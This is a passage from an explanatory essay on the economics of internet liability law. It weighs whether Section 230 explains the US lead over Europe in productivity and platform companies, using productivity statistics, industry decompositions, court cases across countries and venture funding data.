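Isabel Schnabel showed a similar gap in *Navigating stormy waters* (2026), a farewell speech at the European Central Bank. Since the end of 2019, hourly productivity had risen by roughly 17% in both industry and services in the United States, against 4.6% in industry and 3.6% in services in the euro area. These figures come from a description of her chart in *The Fiscal-Policy Divergence*, by the newsletter ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS (2026).

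*The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano, puts growth in output per hour since the mid-1990s at 1.93% a year in the United States and 0.85% in France. Over 30 years, those rates raise output per hour by about 77% in the United States and 29% in France.

| Period | Comparison | US growth per year | European growth per year | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
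| 1980–1995 | US and Europe | 1.3% | 2.3% | −1.0 |
| 1995–2006 | US and Europe | 2.2% | 1.4% | 0.8 |
| About 1995–2024 | US and France | 1.9% | 0.9% | 1.1 |
| 2018–2025 | US and euro area, whole economy | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.7 |
| 2018–2025 | US and euro area, market sector | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.1 |

The last row leaves out government, education, health care and real estate, where output is hard to measure. Changing the period and sectors alone can therefore move the gap from 0.8 to 2.1 points a year. The gap also depends on which countries are included, because the European Union's poorer eastern members have been catching up while Italy has fallen back.

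Europe has lost less ground to the United States in output per person than in output per hour. In *Revisiting the European performance gap vis-à-vis the United States*, Bunel, Clymo and colleagues at the French central bank calculate that GDP per person in the EU was 68% of the American level in 2000 and 65% in 2023. Germany, France and Italy were at least as productive per hour as the United States in 2000, but by 2023 they were 10%, 14% and 28% behind. Europeans made up for much of this decline by working more. Their hours worked per head of population were around 20% below the American figure in 2000 and 10% below in 2023.

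Some of Europe's slow growth in output per hour may be a result of success in the labour market. When a country brings less skilled people into jobs, its average output per hour falls although nobody has become worse at their work. Bunel and colleagues think this explains only part of the slow growth, since output per person of working age also fell behind in the large countries.

### The dispute over prices

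The economist Paul Krugman (2025) asked in *Europe's Tech Lag* whether the gap meant Europeans were becoming poorer relative to Americans. The question became a long public argument after Ackerman (2026), in *Europe's productivity keeps outpacing the US*, pointed to a problem in how the standard statistics convert European currencies into dollars.

Economists convert countries' output into a common currency using purchasing power parities (PPPs), exchange rates based on what money buys in each country. They remove inflation from one country's figures over time with a price index called a deflator. Comparing two countries over 25 years requires both, and economists can combine them in two ways. With constant prices, they take the PPP of one base year and extend the comparison forwards and backwards using each country's inflation-adjusted growth. With current prices, they convert each year's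 output at that year's PPP.

A made-up example shows how the two measures can differ. In the first year, an hour of American work produces 10 units of software and 40 units of everything else, while an hour of European work produces 50 units of everything else. Every unit costs $1, so each hour's output is worth $50. Later, the American produces 20 units of software an hour, but the price of software has halved, so the software is still worth $10.

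- At the old prices, the American hour is worth 20 + 40 = $60 and the European hour $50, so America has pulled 20% ahead.
- At the new prices, the American hour is worth 10 + 40 = $50, and the two are still level.

Both answers are correct. Americans do produce more, but the price of software has halved, so they have to sell twice as much of it to buy the same haircut, and Europeans pay half as much for it.

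The real figures follow a similar pattern. In *Europe Versus America*, Krugman used the Netherlands as his test case. At constant 2020 prices, Dutch output per hour was 25% above the American level in 2000 and has since lost that lead. At current prices, it was slightly above the American level in 2000 and is slightly above it now. He doubts that anyone in 2000 thought the Dutch were a quarter more productive than Americans. He finds the same pattern in OECD data for the euro area as a whole, which show a relative decline at constant prices and no trend at current prices. He has even said that the gap between Europe and America "has, if anything, narrowed" over 25 years.

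Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano reply that a series of current-price comparisons cannot measure growth, because the prices used change every year. France's purchasing power parity (PPP) tracked relative inflation until about 2005 and then drifted away from it. By 2024 the difference was about 18 log points (roughly 20%), enough to cancel nearly all of the measured divergence between France and the United States. They also give a reason for the drift that has little to do with Krugman's falling software prices. Statisticians who compute PPPs look for products that match across countries, while those who compute deflators follow whatever each country buys, so the two price different baskets. They cite a 2026 research note by Robert Inklaar, who matched the price categories across the two methods and still found a large difference.

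The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Krugman says that European productivity has grown more slowly, and Aghion and colleagues accept that falling relative prices are part of the explanation. They also accept that the Dutch really were ahead in 2000. The two sides still disagree about whether the flat line at current prices means anything for living standards. Yeh (2026), in *Understanding the Debate on the US-Europe Paradox*, a brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, sides with neither and concludes that the answer depends heavily on assumptions about the gains from the American IT boom.

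Van Ark judges the measurement problems too small to explain most of the divergence. American statisticians adjust prices for the quality of digital products more aggressively than Europeans do, which may exaggerate the gap, but the American economy probably also has more unmeasured output, which would hide some of it. Errors in measuring prices are also less likely to distort the recent widening than the long-run figures, because the latest PPP benchmark is 2021, in the middle of the 2018–2025 period.

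Advocates of light-touch regulation can safely claim that American output per hour has grown faster than Europe's, but the claim that light rules made Americans richer relative to Europeans depends on disputed evidence. If Section 230 did help produce better and cheaper online services, Europeans have used them too, mostly for free. The law's benefit would then be larger than the growth gap suggests, and Europe would have enjoyed much of it without passing the law.

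### Dividing the gap among industries

In growth accounting, an economy's productivity growth is approximately the sum, over all industries, of each industry's share of output times its own productivity growth, plus an effect from workers moving between industries. An industry can therefore contribute to a gap between two economies because its productivity grew faster in one of them, or because it is a larger part of one of them.

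Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known claim of this sort in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. He wrote that without the tech sector, EU productivity growth over the previous twenty years would have been "broadly at par with the US". Bunel and colleagues tested the idea for France. They calculated how much faster the French economy would have grown if each industry had matched the growth rate of its American counterpart between 2000 and 2019. Three industry groups account for 68% of the difference: computing and electrical equipment, communications, and IT. The next two largest contributors are wholesale and retail trade and administrative support, which in America also came to rely more on IT.

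Van Ark also broke down the 2018–2025 gap using 57 market-sector industries. Giving the euro area the American mix of industries while keeping European growth rates closed only 0.4 points of the gap. Keeping the European mix but using American growth rates for each industry closed 1.9 points. In this calculation, the gap comes mainly from slow growth within Europe's industries, not from a shortage of fast-growing ones.

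This result and Draghi's can both be true. Suppose that software makes up 10% of output on both continents. Its productivity grows by 10% a year in America and 2% in Europe, while productivity in everything else grows by 1% in both places.

- America: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9% a year
- Europe: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1% a year

The whole 0.8-point growth gap comes from tech, as Draghi would say. It also arises entirely within industries, as van Ark would say, because the two economies have the same mix of industries. Doubling the size of Europe's software industry without improving it would raise growth only from 1.1% to 1.2%. A European software industry of American size would therefore do little good unless it also improved at the American pace.

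Estimates of tech's share of the gap differ widely. Van Ark's digital sector, which covers hardware, telecoms, media and software, accounts for just over a third, far less than the 68% that Bunel and colleagues found for France. Trade, professional services and administrative services together account for nearly 40%. Much of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from the periods and countries covered, since Bunel and colleagues stopped in 2019 and looked only at France. In the decade after 1995, according to Bloom and colleagues, productivity in the industries that make computers and chips sped up in Europe about as much as in America. America pulled ahead mostly in the industries that use them heavily, above all wholesale, retail and finance, where Europe missed the acceleration.

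### A ceiling for Section 230

Companies that rely on Section 230 include social networks, search engines, review sites, forums and online marketplaces. Statisticians put most of these under "information service activities", which van Ark reports together with computer programming and consultancy. Productivity in this combined group grew by 10.3% a year in the United States and 1.5% in the euro area between 2018 and 2025. The group accounts for around 20% of the gap.

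Suppose, absurdly, that Section 230 explains every bit of that difference. The market-sector gap was 2.4 − 0.3 = 2.1 points a year, so the law would be responsible for

0.20 × 2.1 ≈ 0.4 points

Without it, American productivity would have grown by 2.0% a year instead of 2.4%, and the euro area's would still have grown by 0.3%, so four-fifths of the gap would remain.

The true figure is very likely much lower. The group includes many companies that write payroll software, run other firms' computer systems or sell consultancy, and these face little risk of a libel suit over a stranger's post. As a hypothetical example, if half of the group's lead came from companies that depend on the law, and the law explained half of those companies' lead, the law's share of the gap would fall to 5%.

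The 20% ceiling could also be too low. It misses Amazon's marketplace and customer reviews, which count as retail. If a quarter of the contribution from trade and business services came from online marketplaces, which is a generous guess, the ceiling would rise to 30%. Platforms may also have made other companies more productive. If search advertising helped a small manufacturer find customers, for example, an industry table would count the gain under manufacturing. The 20% is therefore a ceiling only on what the platforms' own industry contributed. For 2000–2019, the French figures are too coarse to give a useful ceiling, because the 68% mixes websites with chip makers, telephone companies and film studios.

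Timing is a harder problem for the claim than size. American productivity growth sped up in about 1995, before Section 230 and the Framework. Amazon sold its first book in July 1995, Google dates from 1998, Facebook from 2004 and YouTube from 2005. None of them was large enough in the late 1990s to affect national productivity. Growth fell back towards its old rate after about 2005, as social networks were gaining hundreds of millions of users, and it stayed slow for years after the financial crisis.

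A defender of the claim can answer that new technology takes time to raise productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the "productivity J-curve". Companies first spend heavily on data, training and reorganisation, which statisticians record poorly, so measured productivity dips before it rises. On this view, the investments of the 2000s produced the gains of the 2020s. This is a plausible explanation for the second widening of the gap, which van Ark links to cloud computing and AI, but it cannot explain the first, because a delayed effect cannot come before its cause.

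None of these tables can show why an industry grew. Van Ark calls his decomposition an accounting exercise that finds proximate contributions. American programming could have grown by 10.3% a year because of liability law, venture capital, immigrant engineers or a large domestic market, and the table would look the same. A low share does limit how much a policy aimed at that industry can have done directly, but a high share doesn't show that the policy had any effect.

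Krugman's December 2025 post points out, for a different purpose, that real GDP per worker grew much faster in California between 1998 and 2024 than in Texas or the rest of the country as a whole. He says the margin exceeds the one between the United States and Europe. Section 230 is a federal law that applies in all fifty states, so a very large gap in measured productivity can open up between places with identical liability rules simply because the tech industry settled in one of them. Krugman's model assumes that tech stays wherever it happened to start. The law may still have helped the industry grow, and that help would show up in California, but the gap alone is not evidence of it.

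### American companies under European rules

A better test would separate the effect of being an American company from the effect of operating in America. Bloom and colleagues found one in Britain, where American multinationals own thousands of workplaces. They wanted to explain why American shops and wholesalers had gained far more from computers than European ones, even though computers cost about the same everywhere. One possible reason was the American environment, which could include stronger competition, lighter regulation, easier access to risk capital and a bigger market. The other was the way American companies manage people. If the environment mattered most, an American company should lose its advantage when it operates in Europe.

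The first dataset came from the British statistical office and covered more than 11,000 establishments in all private industries except finance between 1995 and 2003. American multinationals owned about 8% of them, multinationals from other countries owned 31%, and purely British firms owned the rest. The important comparison is between the two groups of multinationals, because purely British firms differ from multinationals in many ways.

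In 2001 output per employee was 24% above the industry average in American-owned establishments and 15% above it in those with other foreign owners. The biggest difference was in IT capital per employee, which, relative to the industry average, was 32 percentage points higher in American-owned establishments than in those of other multinationals.

The paper then estimated how much output rose with IT after controlling for labour, materials, other capital, region, age and conditions in each industry each year. The following result is for industries that use IT heavily and compares each establishment with itself over time.

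| Owner | Rise in productivity that goes with doubling IT capital |
|---|---|
| American multinational | 4.9% |
| Other multinational or British firm | 1.2% |

The remaining industries showed no significant difference. American owners also got no more than others from materials or ordinary machinery, so they were probably not just charging higher prices or shifting profits to Britain on paper. The result held with IT measured by the share of workers who used a computer, and with retail and wholesale left out. Japanese and other non-European multinationals, which had also come a long way to set up in Britain, did not share the American advantage.

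American companies might have bought the British establishments that already used computers best. "Americans Do IT Better" checks for this by looking at establishments that changed hands. Before the takeover, those that later went to American buyers got no more out of their IT than those that went to other buyers, but afterwards they got more.

To find out what the new owners had changed, Bloom and colleagues built a second dataset from companies in seven European countries. They interviewed managers about hiring, promotion, pay, retention and removing poor performers, and combined the answers into a score for "people management". American companies scored higher both at home and in Europe. They promoted and rewarded good workers more aggressively and removed weak ones faster. IT raised productivity more in companies with high scores, and after accounting for this, the extra productivity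 American companies got from IT was no longer statistically significant. Bloom and colleagues explain this by arguing that computers help most when a company reorganises its work around them. American banks, for example, used cash machines to cut the number of tellers and moved the remaining staff to selling loans.

The paper also estimates how much this could matter for the growth gap. The return on IT was 3.7% higher at American establishments, and IT capital per hour was rising by about 22% a year on both continents.

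1. In industries that use IT heavily, the American advantage is worth 0.037 × 22 ≈ 0.8 points of growth a year.
2. Those industries employ about half of all workers, so for the whole economy it is worth about 0.4 points.
3. American productivity grew at least 0.8 points a year faster than Europe's between 1995 and 2004, so the advantage accounts for about half of the gap.

"About half" is a rough but reasonable estimate. It assumes that American companies have the same edge at home as in Britain, and that the statistical link between IT and output is causal. The paper concedes that there is no "magic bullet" for establishing causation, although a bias could produce its results only if it affected just IT, just American-owned firms and just the industries where the effect appears.

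The study is a serious problem for the light-touch account of the first decade. An American-owned shop in Birmingham worked under British data protection law, paid British telephone prices and, in the last years of the study, came under the E-Commerce Directive, yet it got more from its computers than a Dutch-owned shop down the road. The advantage came with the owner, so lighter rules at the place of work cannot explain it. If the estimate is right, about half of the early gap is left to be explained by all the features of the American environment together, and internet law is only one of them.

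American conditions could still have shaped the managers. Companies that face fierce competition and few restrictions on firing may learn habits that they later take abroad, and the authors do not treat their two explanations as mutually exclusive. But the rules that would matter here are labour and competition law. Van Ark cites recent evidence that strict employment protection is associated with slower adoption of AI and other technologies that require companies to reorganise their staff. This gives critics of European regulation a decent case against rules on dismissal, but it does not show that shielding websites from lawsuits raised growth.

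The British data also have a limit that favours the light-touch side. They cover companies that use IT and end in 2003, so they don't show whether Google could have started in Munich.

### The largest firms and the youngest

*Europe's Productivity Weakness*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund study by Adilbish, Cerdeiro and colleagues, estimates how much total factor productivity grew at listed companies over the previous two decades. Total factor productivity is output after allowing for capital as well as labour.

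| Listed firms | United States | Europe | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech | 1.5% a year | −0.3% a year | 1.8 |
| Other industries | 2.6% a year | 0.9% a year | 1.7 |

The difference is almost as large outside tech as inside it, which fits van Ark's result better than Draghi's. In these estimates, a company such as a platform that used its market power to raise prices can look more productive than it is, because the price indices cover industries rather than single companies.

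The evidence on young companies supports the light-touch argument more. Fast-growing firms under five years old employ about six times as large a share of the workforce in the United States as in Europe. The median founding year of the ten largest listed companies is 1985 in the United States and 1911 in Europe. Since 2005, American listed companies that already existed in 1995 have outperformed the European stock market by 60%. When Adilbish and colleagues include companies that entered after 1995, the figure rises to 160%. New firms therefore account for most of the American lead in stock market value, and many of the biggest are internet companies. This is the strongest support in these data for the idea that something about America after 1995 was unusually good for new technology firms. However, stock market value is a poor guide to national productivity because it reflects expected profits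 from customers worldwide.

The study gives four main reasons why European firms lag: smaller markets, less finance from shareholders, too few skilled workers and too little venture capital. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argues that digital regulation is not what held Europe back, gives similar reasons. American listed companies issue about twice as much equity as European ones relative to their size, and equity suits research that banks will not lend against. American tech firms spent 12% of their sales on research in 2023, while European ones have spent 3% to 4% in recent decades. Van Ark reports that venture capital investment between 2014 and 2023 totalled €89 billion in the EU and more than €1,000 billion in the United States.

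Internet law is not on the list, but that is weak evidence that it didn't matter. Investors may have put more money into American start-ups partly because the law protected those companies. If so, some of the effect of Section 230 would appear in these data as an effect of venture capital.

Regulation affects the gap most clearly through market size. Trade between EU countries is less than half as intense as trade between American states. Adilbish and colleagues estimate that the remaining barriers work like a tariff of 44% on goods and 110% on services. They call these upper bounds, and an earlier study put the figure for goods at around 10%. Adilbish and colleagues calculate that cutting the barriers to the level between American states could raise productivity by 6.7%. A gain of that size on the euro area's $81 an hour would be about $5, or a quarter of the 2025 gap.

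Differences between national rules are one cause of these barriers, along with language, public procurement and buyers' preference for domestic products. Europe's experience therefore gives some support to the Cato Institute's complaint about patchworks of rules, but less to the call for light regulation.

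## Comparing internet liability laws across countries

In November 2010 David Cameron, then the British prime minister, said Google's founders had told his government that they could not have started the company in Britain. A search engine has to copy much of the web to search it, and Cameron said the founders found British copyright law less friendly to that than American law. A journalist at The Register disputed that they ever said so. The story is doubtful, but it illustrates the claim that lighter law produced the American internet companies. *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (Chander, 2014) made the fullest case for that claim by comparing American law with the laws of Europe, South Korea and Japan.

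### What an investor had to fear

Anupam Chander, then a law professor at the University of California, Davis, accepted that Stanford, Berkeley and nearby venture capital help explain why Silicon Valley overtook other parts of the United States. He doubted that they explain why so few leading internet companies came from other rich countries, which also had engineers and money.

Chander begins by imagining a meeting at a venture capital firm in about 2005. A start-up less than a year old lets people share text, photos and videos. It has millions of users but is losing money and needs a large investment to grow. If the law held the company responsible for what its users posted, the investors could lose everything. Courts could award damages larger than the company's value, or order it to police every post, which would cost more than the site could hope to earn. Chander argues that Section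 230 and the copyright safe harbour removed enough of this risk for American investors to put in the money.

For copyright, the danger was enormous. An American copyright owner can claim a fixed sum for each work without proving any loss, normally between $750 and $30,000, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If users had uploaded 10,000 protected clips and a court held the start-up liable for all of them, the bill would come to

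10,000 × $750 = $7.5 million

at the normal minimum and $1.5 billion at the maximum. Copyright suits did bring down several American start-ups, including Napster, Grokster and MP3.com.

The investor's fear therefore supports the 1998 copyright rule more strongly than Section 230, because libel claims usually arrive one at a time. Stratton Oakmont demanded $200 million from Prodigy but dropped the suit in return for an apology. Section 230 also did not make such claims free to fight. Chander cites a study of court decisions in which the defence failed about a third of the time and often took a year even when it succeeded. Still, an investor in 1996 could not have known whether the next large libel suit would also end with an apology.

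Chander calls the American laws a "cobbled industrial policy" and says that they came at other people's expense. One of those people was the actress Christianne Carafano. Somebody in Berlin posted a fake dating profile with her photographs, home address and telephone number, and a federal appeals court threw out her suit against the dating site because of Section 230. Chander also warns that a law that works in one country may fail in another, and says he has not found "the DNA for economic development". He discloses that Google paid for some of the research through its Research Awards. Google gained a great deal from the laws he credits, so his choice of cases deserves a close look.

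### Court cases in Europe and Asia

His main evidence is a set of foreign cases in which courts or prosecutors took action against online services, or the people behind them, over what users did.

| Year | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Japan | A Tokyo court held the online service Nifty liable for leaving defamatory messages on a forum. A higher court reversed the ruling in 2001. |
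| 2002 | Japan | A court ordered the forum 2Channel to pay 4 million yen (about $40,000) because it refused to remove posts about an animal hospital. |
| 2004 | Japan | Police arrested Isamu Kaneko, who wrote the file-sharing program Winny. A court convicted him in 2006, and the Supreme Court cleared him in 2011. |
| 2007 | South Korea | The Seoul High Court ruled against the file-sharing service Soribada, although it blocked songs that copyright owners had asked it to protect. |
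| 2009 | South Korea | The Supreme Court held four web portals, including Naver and Daum, liable for defamatory posts, and said they had to remove such posts even if the victim had not complained. |
| 2010 | Italy | A court convicted Google executives over a video that ridiculed a disabled child. An appeal court overturned the convictions in 2012. |
| 2011 | European Union | The Court of Justice ruled that eBay could lose its safe harbour if it took an active role in sellers' offers of L'Oréal products, or should have realised that the offers were unlawful. |

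Some of these risks were severe, particularly in Japan. After Kaneko's conviction, a researcher who taught programming told his students to release their software overseas. Japanese copyright law had no general exception like American fair use, so search engines may have infringed copyright there until an amendment took effect in 2010. Google and Yahoo kept their search servers outside the country.

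The European eBay ruling comes closest to a controlled comparison. A year earlier, an American appeals court had largely sided with eBay in a similar case brought by the jeweller Tiffany. The law therefore differed on similar facts, but eBay continued to trade in both Europe and the United States.

The dates of the cases weaken Chander's argument. Four of the seven come from 2007 or later, when Google, Facebook and YouTube already existed, and a 2009 ruling cannot have discouraged a founder in 1998 or 2004. He can answer that the legal uncertainty came before the rulings. As late as 2008, European lawyers described the liability of sites built on users' posts as unsettled, and investors worry about lawsuits before they happen.

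The awards were also small. The largest in Korea was 10 million won, or several thousand dollars, so a thousand such judgments would have cost Naver less than $10 million. Chander thinks portals may have feared that awards would add up. He also thinks an order to redesign a service could do more damage than a fine.

Several of the defendants, including eBay, Google and Yahoo's Korean arm, were American or American-owned, and they faced the same foreign laws as their local rivals. If American law explains their success, it must be because companies are most fragile in their first few years, when most of their users are at home. This is plausible, but Chander supports it with examples and gives no figures on how much money start-ups in each country raised.

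### Europe after its own safe harbour

European governments had until January 2002 to implement the E-Commerce Directive, which included a conditional safe harbour. If liability had been the main obstacle, European platforms should have done better afterwards. Bradford's reply in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) centres on timing. She finds only two notable European laws on the digital economy before 2010, that directive and the 1995 data protection directive, and says the E-Commerce Directive closely resembles Section 230. Europe's rules were more permissive when Google and Facebook started, but no comparable company appeared there.

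Nicklas Lundblad, who used to lead public policy work at Google DeepMind, gives much the same history in an opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis. He calls the directive's protection similar to Section 230 and says that Europe turned to regulation only around 2010. Lundblad wants Europe to put innovation ahead of regulation and Bradford defends its rules, but both accept this account of the early years.

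This history is weaker evidence against Chander than it looks, because a European host, unlike most American ones, loses its protection if it ignores a valid complaint. Chander adds that the European directive leaves out search engines, sets no procedure for complaints and lets courts order a host to prevent future violations.

Bradford also mistakes a shortage of internet statutes for light law. Ordinary libel and copyright law already applied to websites, so adding a safe harbour made the law lighter. When Google started in 1998, the European Union had no common safe harbour, though Germany had passed one the year before. A European founder that year had fewer internet rules to follow than one does today, but may have faced a greater risk of being held liable in court.

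Events after 2002 are harder for Chander to explain. Europeans built social networks, including StudiVZ in Germany, Tuenty in Spain and Skyrock in France. StudiVZ had about 17 million users in 2010, but by mid-2011 Facebook had 44.3% of the German market and its strongest local rival had 9.5%. Facebook won those users while subject to European law. Similarly, American-owned workplaces in Britain got more out of computers than other workplaces that followed the same British rules.

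Chander argues that once American companies were established, authorities could not easily act against a small European network without also threatening Facebook, so the European networks survived. But they had more trouble raising money, and strict laws kept them from trying new features. Protection from Facebook's presence cannot explain Japan's Mixi or South Korea's Cyworld, because Mixi opened in the same month as Facebook and Cyworld opened five years earlier.

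His best example of a law blocking a feature comes from the United States. In 2011 Netflix connected its service to Facebook in 44 of the 45 countries where it operated. It left out the United States because a 1988 law on video rental records set damages of at least $2,500 for each violation. One violation for each of its roughly 20 million American subscribers would have cost $50 billion, more than the company was worth. Netflix and Facebook lobbied Congress, which changed the law. So a single law can stop a product, but this one did not keep Netflix from becoming the world's most popular internet film service.

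### Other reasons for the American lead

Bradford names four conditions that she thinks held Europe back more than its digital regulation did.

1. The European market is fragmented. The Union has 24 official languages and 27 member states with their own rules, whereas Amazon could sell the same English books all over the United States. In a 2019 survey, more than 60% of European businesses called value-added tax procedures a significant obstacle to trade within the Union.
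2. Capital markets are thin. In the 1990s, institutions such as pension funds and universities supplied 56% to 76% of American venture capital, against 13% to 34% in Europe. European funds relied more on banks, which take fewer risks.
3. Bankruptcy law is harsh. In much of Europe a failed founder waits longer to escape from debt and keeps fewer possessions. A study of the United States and ten European countries linked harsher personal bankruptcy rules to less risk-taking by founders.
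4. Europe recruits too little foreign talent. In 2018, 55% of America's billion-dollar companies had an immigrant founder. Nobody has a matching European figure. The nearest one, that fewer than 13% of Europe's billion-dollar start-ups have a founder from an ethnic minority, measures something different.

None of these explanations fits every country. In an OECD study, the personal cost of business failure was among the highest in Sweden, which produced Spotify, and among the lowest in Canada and Turkey, neither of which has produced a company comparable to Google. Bradford herself says that Canada and Australia attract foreign talent better than the EU does.

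She concedes that her list is incomplete and that each item's contribution is hard to measure. Given that concession, her conclusion that regulation is "not where the problem lies" is too strong, at least for liability. She examines in detail how privacy, antitrust and AI rules affect innovation, but gives liability law only a few lines. She shows that there are other large causes, but Section 230 could also have had an effect.

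A rough calculation shows how much room they leave. By the figures Bradford cites, American companies have 73% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms and European companies less than 4%, a ratio of at least 18 to 1. Suppose that each of her four conditions made America twice as good at producing platforms, and that the effects multiply. Together they would account for a ratio of

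2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

and almost nothing would be left for the law to explain. If each was worth only 1.5, they would account for a ratio of about 5, and a factor of 3.6 would remain for liability law and everything else. The multipliers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones well enough to say which case is closer.

### Counting funded start-ups

Masnick (2019) tried to quantify the law's effect in *Don't Shoot the Message Board*, a study published by the Copia Institute, a think tank, and the trade association NetChoice. Using a commercial database, Masnick counted how many social media, e-commerce and cloud computing companies founded between 2000 and 2014 had raised large sums.

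| | United States | Europe | Ratio of counts | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the database | 27,538 | 12,381 | 2.2 | |
| Raised over $10 million | 2,680 (9.7%) | 466 (3.8%) | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Raised over $100 million | 410 (1.5%) | 47 (0.4%) | 8.7 | 3.9 |

Masnick's headline claim is that an American company was five times as likely as a European one to raise over $10 million, and nearly ten times as likely to raise over $100 million. But these figures compare the number of companies that raised each amount, and the database has more than twice as many American companies as European ones. After adjusting for this, the ratios are about 2.6 and 3.9. These also depend on how thoroughly the database covers small companies in each place.

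That gap is still large, but it is the whole difference between American and European funding, whatever the cause. Masnick partly allowed for other causes in another estimate, where he credited Section 230 with doubling or tripling investment in internet platforms. American platforms attracted four to six times as much venture capital as European ones between 2005 and 2007. He assumed that American companies would have raised twice as much as European ones anyway, and attributed the rest to liability law.

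The estimated effect of the law then depends on assuming an ordinary American lead of two to one, which comes from venture capital totals for 1999 and 2000. If that lead had grown to four to one by 2005, the estimate would fall to somewhere between no effect and a 50% increase. The ordinary lead did grow later, and was more than eleven to one in Van Ark's totals for 2014 to 2023, which cover all industries.

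Many companies in the database also faced little legal risk from other people's posts, such as shops that sell their own goods online or firms that rent out computing power. Masnick could have compared the American advantage among these companies with the advantage among social networks in the same data. A larger advantage among the social networks would have been evidence that the law helped.

He came closest to such a test with music streaming. The European safe harbour resembles the American copyright rule, so he expected Europe to do better in industries where the main legal risk is copyright. Between 2000 and 2014, European music streaming companies raised $900 million in 34 funding rounds, while American ones raised just over $300 million in 46. Bradford's four conditions do not easily explain this, because Spotify's founders faced the same languages, investors and bankruptcy courts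 as anyone starting a social network in Stockholm.

However, Spotify and Deezer, the two European companies that raised the most money, mainly stream music under licence from record companies. They hardly depend on a rule about users' uploads, so the similarity of that rule on both continents cannot explain their success. Video-sharing sites do depend on it, and the American site YouTube became far larger than the French site Dailymotion, though both began in 2005. Chander would also reject Masnick's premise that the rules are similar, since he considers European copyright law harsher than American law.

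Masnick acknowledges that it is hard to isolate the effect of one law and calls his paper a starting point. He also reports that stronger protection made no noticeable difference in countries that had few internet entrepreneurs to begin with.

### Canada, Australia, South Korea and China

Canada and Australia share a language, a legal tradition and much of their popular culture with the United States, but neither has an equivalent of Section 230. Canada mostly applies ordinary defamation law to users' posts, so a site that ignores a complaint about a post may become its publisher. Australia gives some protection to hosts that do not know about the content. In 2021 its High Court held that media companies were publishers of other people's comments on their Facebook pages.

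The best-known technology companies from Canada and Australia include Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, and Atlassian, which makes workplace software. Neither depends much on users' posts, which fits Chander's theory. But Vancouver also produced the photo-sharing site Flickr and the dating site Plenty of Fish, and Toronto produced Wattpad, where people publish their own stories, so founders could evidently start such businesses under Canadian law.

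None of the three Canadian companies became a giant on its own. Yahoo bought Flickr, the American company Match Group bought Plenty of Fish, and Naver bought Wattpad. Liability may have discouraged them from staying independent, but Canada also has only about an eighth of America's population, and its founders can easily move to California.

South Korea is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that strict liability keeps platforms from growing. Naver has long handled more Korean searches than Google. In 2011, two years after Naver lost the defamation case, its Japanese subsidiary launched LINE, which became the leading messaging app in Japan, Taiwan and Thailand. Chander's defenders can reply that private messages carry less libel risk than public posts, and that most of the strict Korean rules arrived after the portals had already grown.

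*Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), an article from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, opposes weaker European rules on AI and uses China as its main example. Chinese companies have to train chatbots on government-approved information and follow strict content rules, yet in March 2026 their best models were an estimated two months behind the American ones. Bruegel puts private investment in AI between 2013 and 2024 at $471 billion in the United States, $119 billion in China and about $50 billion in the EU.

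Bradford, however, says that until recently China left its technology companies about as free to grow as the United States did. Jack Ma, a co-founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave the early lack of rules as a reason for its success. These accounts concern different rules, so they conflict less than they seem to. Chinese platforms have long had to remove whatever the government forbids, but for years they faced little pressure over privacy or monopoly. China has also blocked Facebook and YouTube since 2009, which gave local companies an enormous market without their strongest rivals. Platforms can therefore grow very large under heavy liability for political content, but few other countries could copy the conditions in China.

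### Too few countries

The comparison has seven cases, counting Europe as one: the United States, Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and China. At least six factors could explain the differences among them: liability law, market size, venture capital, bankruptcy law, immigration and protection from American competitors. With so few cases, many combinations of these factors fit the record equally well.

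The countries are not independent cases either. People join the social network that their friends use, so one company tends to win in many countries, and Canada has no Facebook of its own partly because the United States produced one. A small early advantage can decide which country the winner comes from. This makes Chander's argument more plausible, because a modest difference in legal risk could have had large consequences, but so could a modest difference in market size or funding.

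Chander's theory would be hard to defend if countries with strict liability had regularly produced public platforms that won users abroad. It would also be hard to defend if the American lead were just as large in businesses that Section 230 does not affect, and this is partly true. American companies also lead in operating systems, business software and chip design, and the IMF economists who studied listed firms found that the productivity gap was about as wide outside tech as within it. The causes of those leads probably helped Facebook too.

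No country with a large single market, plentiful venture capital, lenient bankruptcy law and open immigration has failed to produce platforms because its liability law was strict, which would be the clearest evidence against Bradford. A more realistic test is whether European companies did worse in businesses exposed to libel suits than in other businesses. Europe's successes include Spotify and the Dutch payments company Adyen, and it has no public social network of similar value, as Chander would predict. But a social network also needs to gain users quickly across one big market, which Bradford says Europe lacks. Separating the two explanations requires a place where liability law changed and the size of the market did not.

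## Studies of changes in liability and copyright law

In August 2008, an American appeals court ruling on a cable company's video recorder changed the legal risk for many internet start-ups, while their market, language and investors stayed the same. At about that time, courts in France and Germany were taking a harsher view of similar services. In *Lost in the Clouds* (2015), Josh Lerner, a Harvard Business School professor who specialises in venture capital, and Greg Rafert, of the consultancy Analysis Group, compared what investors did before and after these decisions. Their study is the closest thing to a causal test of whether lighter liability brings in more investment, though it concerns copyright rather than Section 230.

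### The rulings on remote recording

In 2006 Cablevision announced a recorder that needed no box in the customer's home. When a customer pressed "record", the company's servers saved the programme and later played it back. Television companies and other copyright owners sued, arguing that Cablevision was copying and publicly performing their programmes. A trial judge agreed in March 2007. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, reversed the decision in August 2008, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2009.

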